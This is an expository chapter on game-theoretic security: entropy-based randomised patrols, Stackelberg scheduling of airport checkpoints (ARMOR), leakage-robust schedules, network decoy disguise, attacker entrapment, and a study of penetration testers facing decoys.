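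## Randomised schedules for surveillance aircraft and airport checkpoints

A robot patrolling a ring-shaped perimeter needs only one probability because all the segments are alike, but surveillance aircraft and airport police must divide their time between places that differ in importance. One approach is to make the defender as unpredictable as possible while keeping the loss of reward within a chosen limit, which requires no knowledge of what the attacker wants. Another is to estimate the attacker's aims, work out how that attacker would respond to each possible schedule, and pick the schedule with the best result for the defender. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a scheduler of the second kind in August 2007.

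### Trading reward for unpredictability

Paruchuri and colleagues had in mind unmanned aircraft that protect food convoys in a humanitarian crisis. The adversary knows an aircraft's policy and state, but the planners don't know the adversary's aims or abilities. The adversary might jam the sensors, shoot the aircraft down, or attack a convoy while the aircraft is elsewhere. Planners can't calculate the harm without knowing which attack to expect, so they try to make the aircraft's next action hard to guess.

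Their measure of this is entropy, a quantity from information theory. A choice with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ has entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. Entropy is also a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone needs to identify the outcome. For a whole policy, Paruchuri and colleagues add up the entropies of the states, weighting each by how often the aircraft is there. Using the visit counts $x(s,a)$ and starts $\alpha_j$ from the linear program that gave the warehouse robot's optimal policy, the weighted entropy is

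$$H_W(x) = -\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\log\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

In their simulations, an adversary facing a policy with an entropy of 8 needed about nine questions.

The most direct method is to maximise $H_W$ over all policies that earn at least some chosen reward $E_{\min}$. The objective $H_W$ is concave, because $x \log (x/y)$ is jointly convex in $x$ and $y$. Paruchuri and colleagues, however, wrote that it is neither convex nor concave, and thought the method unreliable because a solver would have no guarantee of finishing quickly. Their objection does hold for a variant they also tested, which adds up the entropies without weighting them. Speed was a better reason to look for alternatives, and they proposed two.

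Both start from a highly random policy, usually one that picks every action with equal probability. Call its visit counts $\bar{x}$. The simpler algorithm, CRLP (convex combination for randomization), has three steps:

1. Solve the linear program for the optimal visit counts $x^*$.
2. Set $\beta = \dfrac{r\cdot x^* - E_{\min}}{r\cdot x^* - r\cdot \bar{x}}$, where $r \cdot x$ is the expected reward of $x$.
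3. Return the mixture $x_\beta = (1-\beta)\,x^* + \beta\,\bar{x}$, and divide by the total for each state to get probabilities.

The mixture earns exactly $E_{\min}$. It is also the best policy that makes every visit at least $\beta$ times as often as the random policy does. This is because subtracting the compulsory visits $\beta\bar{x}$ leaves the original linear program scaled down by $1-\beta$, whose solution is $(1-\beta)x^*$.

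For example, the warehouse robot earns 26.7 when it starts in the south room and follows the optimal policy, but only about 9.5 if it tosses a coin at every step. If the owner is willing to give up a fifth of the optimum, $\beta \approx 0.31$. The robot then crosses from the south room with probability 0.65 instead of 1, and stays in the north room with probability 0.91.

CRLP wastes some reward, because it forces the aircraft to keep visiting every place that the random policy visits, however worthless. The other algorithm, BRLP (binary search for randomization), requires randomness only where the aircraft actually goes. Its linear program replaces the compulsory visits with a minimum probability for each action,

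$$x(s,a) \ge \beta\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\sum_b x(s,b),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the random policy. The reward no longer falls in a straight line as $\beta$ rises, so BRLP has to search for the right value. It tries $\beta = 1/2$, solves the program, raises $\beta$ if the reward is above the target or lowers it if not, and repeats with ever smaller steps until the reward is close enough.

For one example, Paruchuri and colleagues report these rewards, with the entropy in brackets:

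| $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRLP's program | 29.14 (3.10) | 26.29 (5.44) | 23.43 (7.48) |
| BRLP's program | 28.57 (4.24) | 25.57 (6.82) | 22.84 (8.69) |

At the same $\beta$, BRLP's program gives more entropy but less reward than CRLP's, so judging which is better requires comparing them at the same reward. CRLP's reward falls in a straight line from 32 with no randomness to 25.57 at $\beta \approx 0.45$, where its entropy is about 6. BRLP has a higher entropy, 6.82, at that reward.

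Tests on ten randomly generated problems, each with 28 to 40 states, showed the same pattern. CRLP was about four times as fast as BRLP but gave 18 percent less entropy. Maximising $H_W$ directly gave 10 percent more entropy than BRLP but took about seven times as long.

Randomising loses more reward when several aircraft must work together. Paruchuri and colleagues also studied two aircraft that cannot communicate and can destroy a landmine only by simultaneously firing at the same side of the road. If each randomises alone, they sometimes fire at different sides and damage the convoy's route. A single aircraft could reach the maximum entropy by giving up half its reward, but the pair could not. In one case, cutting the penalty for a mismatch to a twelfth raised the pair's entropy from 1.87 to 2.53 at the same share of the maximum reward. The perimeter robots avoided such mismatches by sharing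 a random seed.

### Why the least predictable schedule may not be the safest

Entropy measures how hard an action is to guess but ignores what happens when someone guesses correctly. Take the one-night warehouse example again, with 3 at stake in the north room, 1 in the south room, and an intruder who knows only the robot's probabilities:

| Robot's chance of being in the north room | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss |
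|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coin toss has the highest entropy but also the highest loss. Even the completely predictable robot loses less, because it is always beside the expensive stock. A coin toss would be the right choice if the rooms were worth the same, or if the owner had no idea which one the intruder wanted.

In a later paper, *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues recommend the entropy methods when the defender has no model of the adversary. When the defender has even a partial model, they calculate the adversary's best response instead.

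### Committing to a schedule that the attacker can study

Economists call this kind of interaction a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, which may be a set of probabilities, and a follower observes it and responds. In a simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's choice. The usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

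Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, use a small game to show the difference. To make it concrete, suppose that the leader is a railway deciding whether to inspect tickets and the follower is a passenger deciding whether to buy one. The railway's payoff comes first:

| | Passenger cheats | Passenger pays |
|---|---|---|
| Railway doesn't inspect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
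| Railway inspects | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Inspecting lowers the railway's payoff by 1 whatever the passenger does. So if both choose at the same time, the railway never inspects, the passenger cheats, and the railway gets a payoff of 1.

Suppose the railway now announces that it will inspect half the time. The passenger expects 0.5 from either choice. If the indifferent passenger pays, the railway gets half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5. Analysts assume that an indifferent follower makes the choice that is better for the leader. That assumption matters little here, because if the railway inspects 51 percent of the time, the passenger strictly prefers to pay and the railway still gets 2.49.

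The gain depends on the passenger knowing the policy. A passenger who hadn't heard about the inspections would go on cheating, and the railway would get 0.5, which is worse than never inspecting. The railway also has to keep inspecting. Once passengers are paying, it could save money by dropping the inspections, but passengers would notice and start cheating again. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues make this point in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* with a similar game, in which a leader who sticks to the announced policy gets 4 instead of 2.

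If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender never does worse by committing to its best strategy than it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy. The defender can gain from the attacker knowing its strategy because their interests are only partly opposed, just as a homeowner can gain when a burglar learns about the dog.

Once the leader commits to a policy, the follower needs to know only the leader's probabilities and can ignore the leader's payoffs, but the leader must know the follower's payoffs. An airport that publishes its checkpoint probabilities gives attackers all they need to respond, and those probabilities may be wrong if the airport has misjudged the attackers' aims.

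### The scheduler at Los Angeles airport

The airport police could not staff a checkpoint on every road into the airport or send dogs to every terminal. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the police had been alternating their checkpoints, so that one used today would not be used tomorrow. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) took over scheduling the checkpoints in August 2007 and the dog patrols that November.

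For each time slot, the software lists the combinations of checkpoints the police could set up and the attacker's options, which are to use one of the roads or not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage an attacker could do from each road and on the chance of being caught there, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The payoffs aren't zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may welcome the publicity.

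The police may face a well-financed group or an amateur, so ARMOR gives each type $l$ of attacker a probability $p_l$ and its own payoffs. If $x_i$ is the probability of combination $i$, the software solves

$$\max_x \sum_l p_l \sum_i x_i\,R^l_{i,\,j_l(x)}, \qquad \text{where } j_l(x) \text{ maximises } \sum_i x_i\,C^l_{ij} \text{ over } j.$$

Here $R^l_{ij}$ and $C^l_{ij}$ are the payoffs of the police and the attacker when the police use combination $i$ and the attacker picks road $j$. The largest version, for the dog teams, had 784 combinations and eight choices for each type of attacker. ARMOR's solver took under 80 seconds with four types, while an older method could not finish within 20 minutes with more than two.

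ARMOR then draws one combination at random. Suppose the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, A, B and C, and that C leads to nothing valuable. The solution might give A and B a probability of 70 percent and each of the other two pairs 15 percent. Officers can override the draw, but if they forbid a checkpoint on C, the only pair left is A and B, and the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR warns them when an override conflicts sharply with the calculated probabilities.

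Pita and colleagues compared these schedules with ones that gave every combination the same probability, which maximises entropy. On a typical Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams assigned uniformly scored −1.47. ARMOR was almost certain to score higher, because it chooses the schedule that maximises this score. But the size of the gap suggests that the police would waste a lot of effort if they randomised without considering what is at stake.

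An attacker wouldn't need every detail of the model to reconstruct the schedule. When Pita and colleagues varied the share of one attacker type from 10 to 90 percent, the probabilities for pairs of checkpoints barely changed, so the police's private estimate of who might attack gave little protection. The designers describe the number of attacker types in use at the airport as secure information, but when discussing the solver's speed, they write that the airport police considered four necessary.

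### When the police need not know whether anyone is watching

The police should commit to the best Stackelberg strategy if attackers study the schedule. But that strategy may be worse than the Nash strategy if attackers don't, as it was in the railway example when passengers hadn't heard about the inspections.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in a large class of security games, the police can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker can observe it. In these games the attacker picks one target, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The key condition is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. Every best commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

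The proof uses minimax schedules, which make the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible. Suppose that the best commitment weren't minimax. The police could then take a minimax schedule and reduce the cover on the targets that the attacker had been choosing, just enough to keep them the most attractive. The attacker would still choose among those targets, but they would be better guarded than under the original commitment, so the police would gain. That contradicts the assumption that the original commitment was the best. The proof needs the condition because the police can reduce cover in this way only if guards can skip part of an assignment.

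It remains to show that every minimax schedule is also a Nash strategy. Game theorists have long known this for zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues turn a security game into a zero-sum one by replacing the defender's payoffs with the attacker's, reversed. The new payoffs change how much the defender gains from guarding each target, but rescaling the attacker's probabilities makes up for it exactly:

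$$\bar{a}_i \propto a_i\,\frac{\Delta U_d(t_i)}{\Delta U_a(t_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of an attack on target $t_i$, $\Delta U_d$ is what the defender gains from guarding it, and $\Delta U_a$ is what the attacker loses. The defender's Nash strategies are the same in both games.

One of their examples can be adapted to an airport. A single dog team guards three terminals, and the attacker gains 1 from any attack that the team misses. The police gain 1 from catching an attacker at terminal A, 2 at B and 3 at C, and nothing from a missed attack. The team should visit each terminal about a third of the time. An attacker who has studied this schedule is indifferent between the terminals, so the police can draw the attack to C by cutting the cover there slightly, which gives them about 1. If the schedule cannot be observed, the attacker's Nash strategy is to choose A, B and C with probabilities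 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The police then get 6/11, and no other schedule would give them more.

The right schedule is therefore the same in both cases, although its value differs. It also doesn't protect the police against every attacker, because one who went to terminal A for no good reason would leave them with only 1/3. Visiting A, B and C in the proportions 6, 3 and 2 would guarantee the police 6/11 against any attacker, but they would give up the chance of getting 1 from an attacker who acts on what the schedule reveals.

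The Los Angeles checkpoints meet the condition because each one covers a single road. Federal air marshals, who guard flights in plain clothes, do not meet it, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. A marshal could meet it by travelling as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to promise not to intervene in a hijacking on that leg, and attackers would have to believe the promise.

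Another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, put in terms of flights, shows what can then go wrong. One marshal can take either of two round trips, and only the first has flights worth attacking. The defender's payoff again comes first:

| Attack on the first trip | Marshal on board | No marshal |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | 10, 2 | 9, 5 |
| Return flight | −2, 3 | −3, 4 |

If the marshal always takes the first trip, the attacker chooses the return flight and the defender gets −2. If the attacker knows that the marshal takes it only half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from either flight. Assuming the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the attacker chooses the outbound flight and the defender gets 9.5. Although nobody would attack the flights the marshal takes the other half of the time, taking them keeps the attacker from choosing the return flight.

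If the attacker isn't watching and picks the return flight, the half-time schedule gives the defender −2.5 instead of −2. The defender risks 0.5 for a possible gain of 11.5, so committing is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 24 chance that the attacker is watching.

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker struck one target and guards had to cover several together, fewer than 6 percent of games had a best commitment that was not a Nash strategy. That share fell to zero as the number of possible assignments grew.

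The conflict was much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one of their games, the police have a single guard and greatly fear an attack on one target, but a guard there would do little to limit the damage. The guard should be there two-thirds of the time if attackers are watching, to deter them, but should go elsewhere if they aren't, since the guard then can't deter anyone. With two simultaneous attacks, the police get −5 from an observed commitment and −12.5 in the Nash equilibrium. For games like this, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker has a known chance of seeing the defender's probabilities. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) also covers uncertain surveillance.

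### Attackers who watch for a week

The usual argument for assuming that attackers know the schedule, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that a defender can build a reputation for choosing actions with particular probabilities. But *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many attackers do little surveillance, and even a diligent one may be unable to track plainclothes police.

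Records from Los Angeles show how little a short period of watching might reveal. Pita and colleagues give each checkpoint's share of use during the same shift in two different weeks:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| Week 2 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

An attacker who watched only in the first week would conclude that the police never used checkpoint 4. The percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week. If the police chose checkpoint 4 with a probability of about 7 percent, its average share over the two weeks, and drew each placement independently, an observer would not see it used at all in about one week out of five.

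Such mistakes can only help the defender in a zero-sum game, but in other games they may do harm, because the attacker may avoid the target the defender was steering the attacker towards. For example, if an attacker misreads the dog team's schedule and goes to terminal A, the police get a payoff of 1/3 instead of 1. Some researchers have therefore modelled attackers who get only a limited number of observations.

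### When part of the draw leaks

An attacker who watches for long enough learns the probabilities behind a randomised schedule, but may also see part of the schedule drawn for that day. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) reports that some poachers watch rangers on patrol before deciding where to go.

As the warehouse example showed, randomising is useless if the attacker sees the entire draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that the defender's expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from the fixed arrangements, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

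Observing one site can be nearly as damaging. Xu and colleagues describe two rangers who protect four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The rangers choose at random from three daily plans, which together give every area the intended amount of cover. But a poacher who checks a single area in the morning always knows one that will be unguarded in the afternoon. If rangers are in the area he checks, they are following the third plan, which leaves two areas unguarded in the afternoon. If they aren't, they are following one of the other two plans, both of which leave the bottom-left area unguarded then.

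Scheduling software tends to create this weakness because mixing a few plans is quick to compute. Some leakage is unavoidable, though. In the longer version of the paper, Xu and colleagues prove that if guards cover a site only some of the time, seeing whether they are there always reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other sites, because a guard at one site can't be at another.

The damage depends on how the defender combines the assignments. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two guards protect four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender's payoff is 1 if a guard is there and −2 if not. For target 3 or 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. With no leak, the best schedule covers each of targets 1 and 2 for two-thirds of the time and each of targets 3 and 4 for one-third, so the defender's expected payoff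 is 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

The simplest way to achieve this is to send one guard each to targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and otherwise to targets 3 and 4. But an attacker who can see target 1 then knows where both guards are, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −4/3. If the defender knows that the attacker can see target 1, it does best to guard that target every time and move only the other guard, which gives an expected payoff of −1/3. This is a form of pooling, because target 1 looks the same wherever the other guard is sent.

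The later paper recommends a method that doesn't require knowing where the leak is. The defender first works out how often to cover each target, as if nothing leaked. Among all the ways of combining assignments that give this cover, the defender then uses the one with the highest entropy. In the four-target example, that means guarding targets 1 and 2 together 38 percent of the time, targets 3 and 4 together 5 percent of the time, and each of the other four pairs 14 percent of the time. The defender's expected payoffs are:

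| Schedule | No leak | Target 1 leaks | Target 2 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards always at 1 and 2 or at 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Same cover, maximum entropy | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Best schedule for a leak at target 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

The schedule designed for a leak at target 1 performs very well if the defender is right about the leak, but is the worst of the three if target 2 leaks instead. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a false rumour about which target is under observation. The maximum-entropy schedule does not reduce the defender's payoff when there is no leak, and when there is one, its payoff is close to −0.89, the best possible for a known leak with the same cover.

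Entropy works better here than it did for the surveillance aircraft because the stakes determine how often guards cover each target, and entropy is used only to choose how to combine the assignments.

The main obstacle is computation. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard when any target could leak, even if only one leaks at a time and guards can go anywhere, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Xu and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where only a few targets could leak. Sampling from the maximum-entropy schedule is also intractable in general when patrols move through space and time, but the researchers found efficient methods for a fixed number of guards and for air marshals on round trips. When the longer version was written, a program based on their method was being tested for the air marshals' scheduling software.

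### Evidence from the field

Several US agencies have adopted schedulers based on Stackelberg games. In *Game Theory for Security*, An and Tambe list systems for air marshals on international flights from 2009 and for Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour from 2011 and later in New York. These deployments show that large organisations can compute such schedules and are willing to follow them, but they do not show that the schedules prevent attacks.

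The airport police told Pita and colleagues that ARMOR had relieved them of drawing up schedules. Officers also made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had placed, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues say that this was not a controlled experiment and that ARMOR wasn't necessarily responsible for the arrests. Nobody can tell whether the new schedule was better without knowing how many armed drivers got through, or how many the old alternating checkpoints would have caught.

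Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one would be likely under either schedule. A well-chosen commitment should lead attackers who study the checkpoints to give up, but the police cannot count those who do. For the Coast Guard system, An and Tambe mention a comparison with human-made schedules and an analysis by a team of mock attackers. Such a team can find predictable patterns, but its members don't risk prison and may not share a real attacker's goals.

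Fare evasion is easier to study than terrorism because it happens every day. The Los Angeles Metro carried about 300,000 passengers a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. An and Tambe report that the sheriff's department was testing randomised ticket inspections there and measuring the revenue recovered. A comparison with the old inspections on similar lines could show whether passengers respond to a schedule they have come to know, as the railway example assumes. It would provide weaker evidence about terrorists, who can't test a checkpoint every day.

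## Network decoys when the attacker knows decoys are in use

Checkpoints and patrols protect a target by putting a guard near it, but a network administrator can also change what the targets look like. Intruders usually scan a network before attacking to find out which operating system and services each machine runs. The administrator controls how the machines respond to these scans, and can make a database look like an idle test machine or the reverse. The administrator can also add honeypots, machines whose only purpose is to attract intruders and expose them.

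How much an attacker's knowledge of the decoys weakens the defence depends greatly on what the attacker knows. An attacker may know only that some machines are fake. A better-informed attacker knows the rule that decides how each kind of machine appears, and some attackers can recognise a fake when they see one.

### Choosing how machines answer a scan

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) models the problem as a zero-sum Stackelberg game. The defender first decides how every machine will answer a scan, and the attacker then picks one machine to attack. The defender commits to a single scheme rather than randomising, because administrators rarely reconfigure their networks.

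Let $U_f$ be what the attacker gains from a machine of type $f$, and let $\phi_{f,a}$ be the number of machines of type $f$ to which the defender gives appearance $a$. Machines with the same appearance are indistinguishable, so an attacker who goes for appearance $a$ hits one of them at random and expects to gain

$$\bar U_a = \frac{\sum_f \phi_{f,a}\,U_f}{\sum_f \phi_{f,a}}.$$

The "powerful" attacker knows the values and the whole scheme $\phi$, perhaps through an insider or a leak, and attacks the appearance with the highest $\bar U_a$. The "naive" attacker ignores the scheme and ranks appearances in a fixed order that the defender knows.

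Suppose that a network has one database worth 12 to the attacker and three idle machines worth nothing. The naive attacker always goes for whatever looks like a database. The attacker's expected gain is:

| Scheme | Naive attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine answers truthfully | 12 | 12 |
| Database looks idle, all three idle machines look like databases | 0 | 12 |
| Database looks idle, one idle machine looks like a database | 0 | 4 |
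| All four look alike | 3 | 3 |

The second scheme works by misleading the attacker. It defeats a naive attacker completely, but an informed attacker knows that the only machine that looks idle is the database and goes straight to it. Making all four machines look alike, which is called pooling, leaves even the informed attacker with a one-in-four chance of picking the database.

The third scheme is a compromise that uses one fake database, which is enough to attract the naive attacker, and hides the real one among three machines that look idle. It beats pooling unless the chance that the attacker is informed exceeds three in four. The second scheme used more fake databases than necessary, which left no idle-looking machines to hide the real one among.

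These figures are for a single attempt. An attacker who can try several machines without getting caught finds the database within four attempts if the machines all look alike, and within three under the compromise. The disguise then only delays the attack, although each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice it. Schlenker and colleagues' model doesn't cover repeated attacks.

### Finding the best disguise

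No scheme can reduce the informed attacker's expected gain below the average value of all the machines. Giving machines different appearances divides them into groups, and at least one group must have an average value at or above the overall average. Schlenker and colleagues conclude that if every machine can take the same appearance, the defender can do no better than to make them all look alike.

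Often the defender can't make all the machines look alike, because a Windows machine may be unable to pass for a particular Linux server, or the disguise may cost too much. In one of the paper's examples, three machines are worth 10, 0 and 6. The first can take only appearance A and the third only appearance B, but the worthless machine can take either. If the worthless machine takes A, an informed attacker expects 5 from A and 6 from B, and chooses B. If it takes B, the attacker expects 10 from A and 3 from B, and chooses A. The defender therefore does best by giving it appearance A and losing 6, slightly more than the average of 5.3 across all three machines. If the defender knew that a naive attacker would always choose B, giving the worthless machine appearance B would cut the loss to 3, but the loss would be 10 if the attacker turned out to be informed.

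In general, the defender facing an informed attacker solves

$$\min_{u,\,\phi}\ u \quad \text{subject to} \quad u\sum_f \phi_{f,a} \;\ge\; \sum_f \phi_{f,a}\,U_f \ \text{ for every appearance } a,$$

where $\phi$ must give every machine an appearance it can take and keep the total cost within a budget. The constraint makes $u$ at least as large as the attacker's expected gain from any appearance. It multiplies two unknowns, $u$ and $\phi$, but Schlenker and colleagues rewrite it as a mixed-integer linear program, a form that standard solvers accept.

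The defender's problem is NP-hard when the attacker knows decoys are in use, because balancing the averages of two groups can be as hard as splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, which is known to be hard. Against a naive attacker, the problem is easy if disguises are free. For each appearance the attacker might choose, the defender finds the least valuable group of machines that could have it, then keeps the best result. With a limited budget, the naive-attacker problem is also NP-hard, because the defender must choose which valuable machines to disguise.

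Schlenker and colleagues also tested a faster method, which assigns appearances one machine at a time, each time keeping the value of the attacker's best option as low as possible. It repeats this for 1,000 random orderings of the machines and keeps the best scheme. On simulated networks of 15 machines, it took less than a second, and the defender's loss was 1.76 to 3.40 percent above the optimum.

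Misjudging the attacker hurt the defender far more in these simulations. Schemes designed for a naive attacker did much worse against an informed attacker than schemes designed for an informed one, except on the smallest networks, of five machines. Schemes designed for an informed attacker also did much worse than necessary against a naive one.

Real attackers probably fall between the two. In *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020), the defender learns from past attacks how much an attacker cares about each visible feature of a machine, such as its operating system or open ports. The attacker usually picks machines with attractive features but sometimes picks others. An attacker who knows the defender is learning could deliberately attack the wrong machines to mislead the defender, and Shi and colleagues prove that the method tolerates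 some of this.

The theorem covers only an attacker who rarely falsifies attacks, though. Suppose there are ten features, every machine draws at least 5 percent of attacks, and the defender uses the test configurations Shi and colleagues suggest. The theorem then guarantees that the defender learns the attacker's preferences to within a factor of 1.3 only if the attacker falsifies no more than about one attack in 8,000. The model also assumes that the attacker still chooses by appearances once the learning is over, so it doesn't cover someone who knows what the appearances conceal.

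### Whether a public scheme can deceive anyone

Hespanha, in *Application and Value of Deception*, objects to using Stackelberg games for this purpose. He argues that Stackelberg policies depend on trust and are therefore "clearly the wrong framework for deception", since a human leader would first think of announcing a false policy.

The objection is good when the attacker has only the defender's word for the policy. In Schlenker and colleagues' model, however, the attacker learns the policy from a leak or an insider, so the defender has no chance to lie about it. The defender can still hide which machine is the database.

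Hespanha's own games support this reply. He looks for a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and points out that a player using an equilibrium policy is safe even if the opponent discovers it. He also shows that such a policy can include deception.

In one of his games, a defender protects two targets with three units, placing two at one target and one at the other. The attacker wants to strike the weaker target but has only an unreliable sensor. The defender can camouflage every unit, or leave the lone unit exposed so that the weaker target looks well defended.

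Suppose the sensor detects something 30 percent of the time at a target with one camouflaged unit, 50 percent at a target with two camouflaged units, and 80 percent at a target with one exposed unit. A detection is then evidence of the stronger target if the defender always camouflages everything, but of the weaker target if the defender always exposes the lone unit. An attacker who knows that the defender always exposes the lone unit will attack where the sensor detects something.

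Hespanha's solution is to mix the two. With these numbers, the defender should expose the lone unit 40 percent of the time. The sensor then detects something at the weaker target with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.5,$$

exactly as often as at the stronger one. An attacker who knows all these percentages still learns nothing from the sensor and may as well toss a coin. The exposed unit doesn't fool this attacker into a false belief. It makes the sensor useless, which is pooling achieved by randomising.

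If the sensor detects two camouflaged units more often than one exposed unit, no mixture can make the targets look alike, and the attacker gains from using the sensor. The method also requires the defender to split the units between the targets, which is a poor defence if stopping an attack takes three units together.

### Steering an intruder into a trap

A more ambitious defence changes what happens to the intruder after the attack begins. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief in a showroom with automatic doors. The thief has a map and believes the doors open at random, but a hidden defender chooses which one opens. The defender tries to guide the thief into a trap room, which is on the map but not marked as a trap. In a network, the defender might choose which password an intruder obtains from a break-in.

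The method works in three steps:

1. The defender takes the thief's own model of the showroom, an MDP with random doors and no traps, and computes $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the thief would expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.
2. It predicts the thief's actions with the rule $P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$. The thief usually does what looks best but sometimes wanders, less often when $\kappa$ is large.
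3. It solves a second MDP, whose states include the thief's position, the action the thief is taking and the number of interventions left. Its solution tells the defender which door to open.

In simulations on a nine-by-nine grid, this reduced the intruder's average reward from 0.83 to 0.24. In some other tasks, the reward fell to zero because the intruder always ended up in a trap. The intruder's moves in these tests went wrong half the time even without a defender, which made it fairly easy for the defender to disguise its interference as chance.

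The prediction in the second step fails against an attacker who knows the policy, because it assumes that the thief plans with random doors and harmless rooms. An informed thief would plan with the doors the defender will actually open and would avoid the traps, so the probabilities in the defender's MDP would be wrong. Cates and colleagues prove that the defender's interventions never increase the intruder's expected reward, but only for an intruder who behaves as predicted. Controlling the doors would still be useful against an informed thief, but the defender would have to plan for the thief's best response.

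The defence is also vulnerable to a thief who merely becomes suspicious. Cates and colleagues therefore limit the defender to the first $K$ steps. They compare the thief's model with one in which every state is equally likely to follow every other, and choose $K$ so that the defender stops before the second model could explain events better.

That alternative is too implausible to test whether the thief would become suspicious in their own example. If the thief thinks three doors are equally likely, one of them opening ten times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 59,000. But if the showroom has 20 states, the alternative gives each step a probability of only 1/20, so the thief's original model fits better however long the run continues. A real thief would compare the original model with the possibility that someone was holding the door open, and would soon catch on. An informed thief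 wouldn't need to work this out, and could wait in a safe room until the $K$ steps were over.

### Professional testers who knew there might be deception

In the models, attackers know either the whole scheme or nothing. A vague warning is more common, and an experiment tested its effect on professional penetration testers, who break into networks to find their weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes the experiment's design, which varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the testers were told about deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the testers got.

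Each tester spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines do but on which every attack failed. The researchers warned some testers with decoys and some without, telling them only that there might be deception on the network. They analysed data from 123 of the 139 participants.

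Many testers tried EternalBlue, a well-known way of exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing, which the researchers had left unrepaired on several real machines. The table shows how often a detection program flagged these attempts on real machines, and how many success and failure messages appeared on the testers' screens:

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
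|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average alerts from real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Success messages, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| Failure messages, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

Decoys slowed the testers down. Testers who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful attacks than those who faced none. Six testers with decoys took valuable files, compared with 13 without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

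Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys combined with a warning impeded attackers the most. Warned testers aimed a common attack tool at an average of 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned testers. The warned testers also touched their first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because some went looking for the deception. One wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". This tester was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

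The evidence that the warning helped the defender is weaker than the evidence that the decoys did. Compared with unwarned testers facing decoys, warned testers made fewer recorded EternalBlue attempts on real machines, but their screens showed slightly more successes. Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, while 22 unwarned testers did. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues read this as slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made testers more careful about where they logged in. The researchers made many comparisons and left out most of the non-significant ones for lack of space, which makes it harder to judge how many of the significant results arose by chance.

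Warning testers about deception when the network had no decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some of them still blamed their failures on deception. The researchers suspect that the simulated network, unlike a real one, had too few faults and oddities for a suspicious intruder to misinterpret.

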